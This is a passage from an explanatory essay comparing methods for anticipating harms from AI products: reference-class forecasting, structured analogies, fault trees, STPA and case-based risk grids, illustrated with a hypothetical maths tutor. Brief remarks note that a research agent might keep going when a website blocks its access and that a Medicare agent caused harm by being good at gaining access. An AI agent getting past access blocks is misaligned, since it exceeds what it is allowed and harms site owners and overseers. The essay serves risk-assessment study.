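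Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objected to loose comparisons in *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* (2008). His example was the argument that artificial neural networks would become intelligent because they were complicated and highly interconnected, like the brain. He replied that two things that share one property need not share another, and that people should ask how a thing works inside before asking what it resembles. Neural networks did later produce very capable systems, but nobody could have predicted from the resemblance alone when that would happen or which designs would work.

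Yudkowsky accepted the outside view for projects that closely resemble many earlier ones, as when a student estimates the date they will finish an essay. For something new, people can choose whichever reference class supports their conclusion. A maker who wants to launch the tutor will call it educational software, a critic will call it a companion chatbot, and each can accuse the other of ignoring the base rate.

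In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that "outside view" had come to cover too many methods. People used it for extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for bias or rejecting an idea because it sounded strange. The evidence that forecasters do well when they start from the frequency of similar events does not automatically support these other methods. He recommended dropping the phrase and naming the specific method instead.

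Kahneman and Lovallo's argument withstands these objections where the class is fairly obvious, as with school curricula or railways. But the objections do show that an assessor needs some idea of what causes a harm before she can choose a class for it. Memory matters much more to the risk of exposed confidences than to the risk of wrong answers, so she could reasonably use chatbots with memory as the class for exposed confidences and tutoring software as the class for wrong answers.

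### Forecasting from several analogies

Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong tested a procedure for using cases more carefully in *Structured analogies for forecasting* (2007). Experts read descriptions of eight real conflicts, such as a pay dispute and a hostile takeover, with the identities disguised and a short list of possible outcomes. They listed similar cases, rated how similar each one was, and stated which listed outcome it suggested. An administrator then used the outcome suggested by the highest-rated case as the forecast, so the experts could not set their own analogies aside in favour of a hunch.

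| Method | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 28% |
| Experts without a procedure | 32% |
| Structured analogies | 46% |
| Structured analogies from experts with at least two analogies and direct experience of the closest | 60% |

Working together did not make the experts more accurate. The last figure may be higher partly because people who can list several cases and have lived through one probably know more about such conflicts. The improvement from 32% to 46% is better evidence for the method, but it still failed more than half the time.

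The experts also chose from a list of outcomes, while an AI assessor has to think of the possible harms herself. She could use the procedure for a narrower question, such as whether a school will discipline a pupil over something in the tutor's logs.

Green reported in 2005 that groups of students who acted out the parties' roles in the same conflicts reached the real outcome about 62% of the time. This suggests that where a company can safely simulate a situation, it may learn more from doing so than from studying old cases.

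Dan Lovallo, Carmina Clarke and Colin Camerer studied business forecasts in *Robust analogizing and the outside view* (2012). In one study, private equity investors forecast the return on a current deal and then recalled comparable deals. Their forecasts tended to be higher than the returns on the recalled deals, and some investors lowered their forecasts after making the comparison. In the other study, the researchers predicted films' box office revenue from sets of earlier films, giving more weight to those that people judged more similar. These predictions were better than those based on only the most similar film.

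Financial returns and film revenues are easier to compare than harms, because every deal and film has a figure, including the failures. A weighted average of the closest cases in an incident database would always predict harm, because every case there involves harm. This method is better suited to a company's own reviews, if the company has recorded what happened after each approval.

### Starting from causes

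In CASMI's *Suite of Approaches That Can Be Applied to Uncover Possible Harm*, Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, recommends looking for earlier cases first, but accepts that a product may be too new to have useful ones. He suggests that its makers then change their assumptions and see what follows. If Facebook charged a subscription, for instance, it would have less reason to keep people on the site all day, so the risk of addiction comes partly from the business model. The maker of the maths tutor could ask what would change if the tutor kept nothing from one day to the next. Hammond also recommends having prospective users write both good and bad scenarios. For the tutor, these could be pupils, who may know better than engineers who looks over whose shoulder.

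Engineers in older industries have more systematic methods. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) define risk modelling as setting out the causal steps from a source of danger to a harm and estimating how likely and how severe each scenario is. They think AI developers too often measure only what a model can do, although capability is just an input to the risk.

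A *fault tree* is one such method. The assessor starts with the harm and works backwards through the events that could produce it. For the tutor, the harm might be that somebody reads what a pupil typed in confidence. This requires the pupil to confide something and at least one other person to see it. Suppose that 30% of pupils confide something in a year, and that a teacher then sees it with probability 10%, a relative on a shared computer with probability 5%, and a stranger through a data leak with probability 1%. If these events are independent, the probability of the harm for any one pupil is:

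0.30 × [1 − (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.99)] ≈ 0.046

In a school of 1,000 pupils, that is about 46 a year. Blocking teachers' access would reduce the number to about 18. These figures are invented, but the tree shows which control would help most, which a list of past incidents rarely does.

The assumption of independence could be badly wrong. Teachers may mostly open the logs of pupils who seem unhappy, and those pupils are also the most likely to confide. If teachers read 40% of the confidences, the total rises from 46 to about 131. Touzet and colleagues criticise published attempts to quantify AI risk for neglecting such dependencies.

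Another method is *failure mode and effects analysis*, in which the assessor asks how each part of a system could fail and what would follow. It might miss the tutor's main danger, because the memory causes harm while working as designed. *Systems-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, covers dangerous interactions as well as broken parts. For each instruction that controls the system, the assessor asks what would happen if somebody gave it wrongly, failed to give it, gave it at the wrong time or ended it too soon.

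An assessor applying STPA to OpenAI's research agent would ask what would make the agent stop when a website blocks its access. If nothing would, she has found the danger without knowing of any earlier breach. Leveson and John Thomas report in their *STPA Handbook* (2018) that in comparisons the method found every causal scenario that older methods did and many more. However, they are its leading advocates, and nobody can say whether assessors would have applied it well to this agent in June.

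In *ECHO*, Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali begin with known sources of bias, such as training data that leave out some groups. They turn each source into short stories about diagnosis or hiring, and ask people and a language model which harms could follow. This can link a design decision to a harm before anyone has built the product, although the links show what people find plausible rather than what has happened.

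All these methods take time and specialist knowledge, and an assessor can spend weeks on a tree that omits the branch that matters. Touzet and colleagues also acknowledge that there is little historical data on AI for estimating probabilities, so many of the figures must come from expert judgement. They recommend updating the model as incidents occur. A past case is useful even if it resembles the new product in only one respect, because it can supply a missing branch or correct a single number.

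### Patterns drawn from many cases

Saxena and colleagues tried to spare assessors the search for precedents by studying 774 cases in advance. Only 261 of these were cases of harm, although the paper describes them all that way. The researchers collected 478 harmful cases from AIAAIC, the AI Incident Database and published studies, then merged those with similar causes and outcomes, which left 261. They added 64 widely used applications, such as Siri, and 449 industry case studies. These additions allowed them to compare harmful uses with apparently successful ones, though a company's account of its own success may omit harm.

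The researchers labelled every possible cause they could see in each case, then grouped the labels in weekly discussions over 12 months. They produced seven three-by-three grids. One compares how well an AI system is likely to perform with how well it must perform to be useful and safe. Others cover the quality of its data, the severity of its errors and how easily people can detect them. A team places its idea on each grid to see whether it falls in a high-risk area.

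One of their examples shows what the grids can add to a search for similar cases. Thomson Reuters sold fraud detection software for retail and banking, and later offered fraud detection to government agencies that pay benefits. The earlier success was a weaker precedent than it seemed, because banks had clean transaction records and could hold a suspicious payment until somebody checked it. The benefits software relied on patchy public records, credit reports and social media, and a mistake could leave a family without income. Saxena and colleagues report that it deprived about 600,000 people in California of benefits. They warn against moving an AI application from one field to another by analogy alone.

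They chose this example and the others after the outcomes were known, so hindsight may have influenced where they placed each product on the grids. They did not have independent teams use the grids on new products and wait for the results.

The grids would also have been little help with the three deployments tested above. Saxena and colleagues excluded deliberate misuse, such as deepfake pornography, and say that the grids are not meant to capture unintended violations of privacy. They concentrate on AI that performs worse than its task requires. Grok's editing tool caused harm by doing what users asked, and the Medicare agent by being good at gaining access. A maths tutor that perfectly remembered everything students confided in it could also look safe on a grid that compares expected with required performance.

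Ikhsan, Kiesling and colleagues, in *Pattern-based AI Risk Assessment*, attach general risks to the parts of a system. In their example, a language model sorts terms into categories and may put a term in the wrong one. In a medical system, it might file a wrist bone under the forearm, and a patient could receive the wrong treatment. In an online shop, the same error would put a product on the wrong page and lose sales. The risk pattern applies to both systems because they share the same part, and the assessor then works out the consequences for each setting.

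Such a library can save work for a company that builds many systems from similar parts. It saves less work for a single product, because somebody first has to model the system, its users and the decisions that depend on it. The library also cannot return risks that nobody has described yet.
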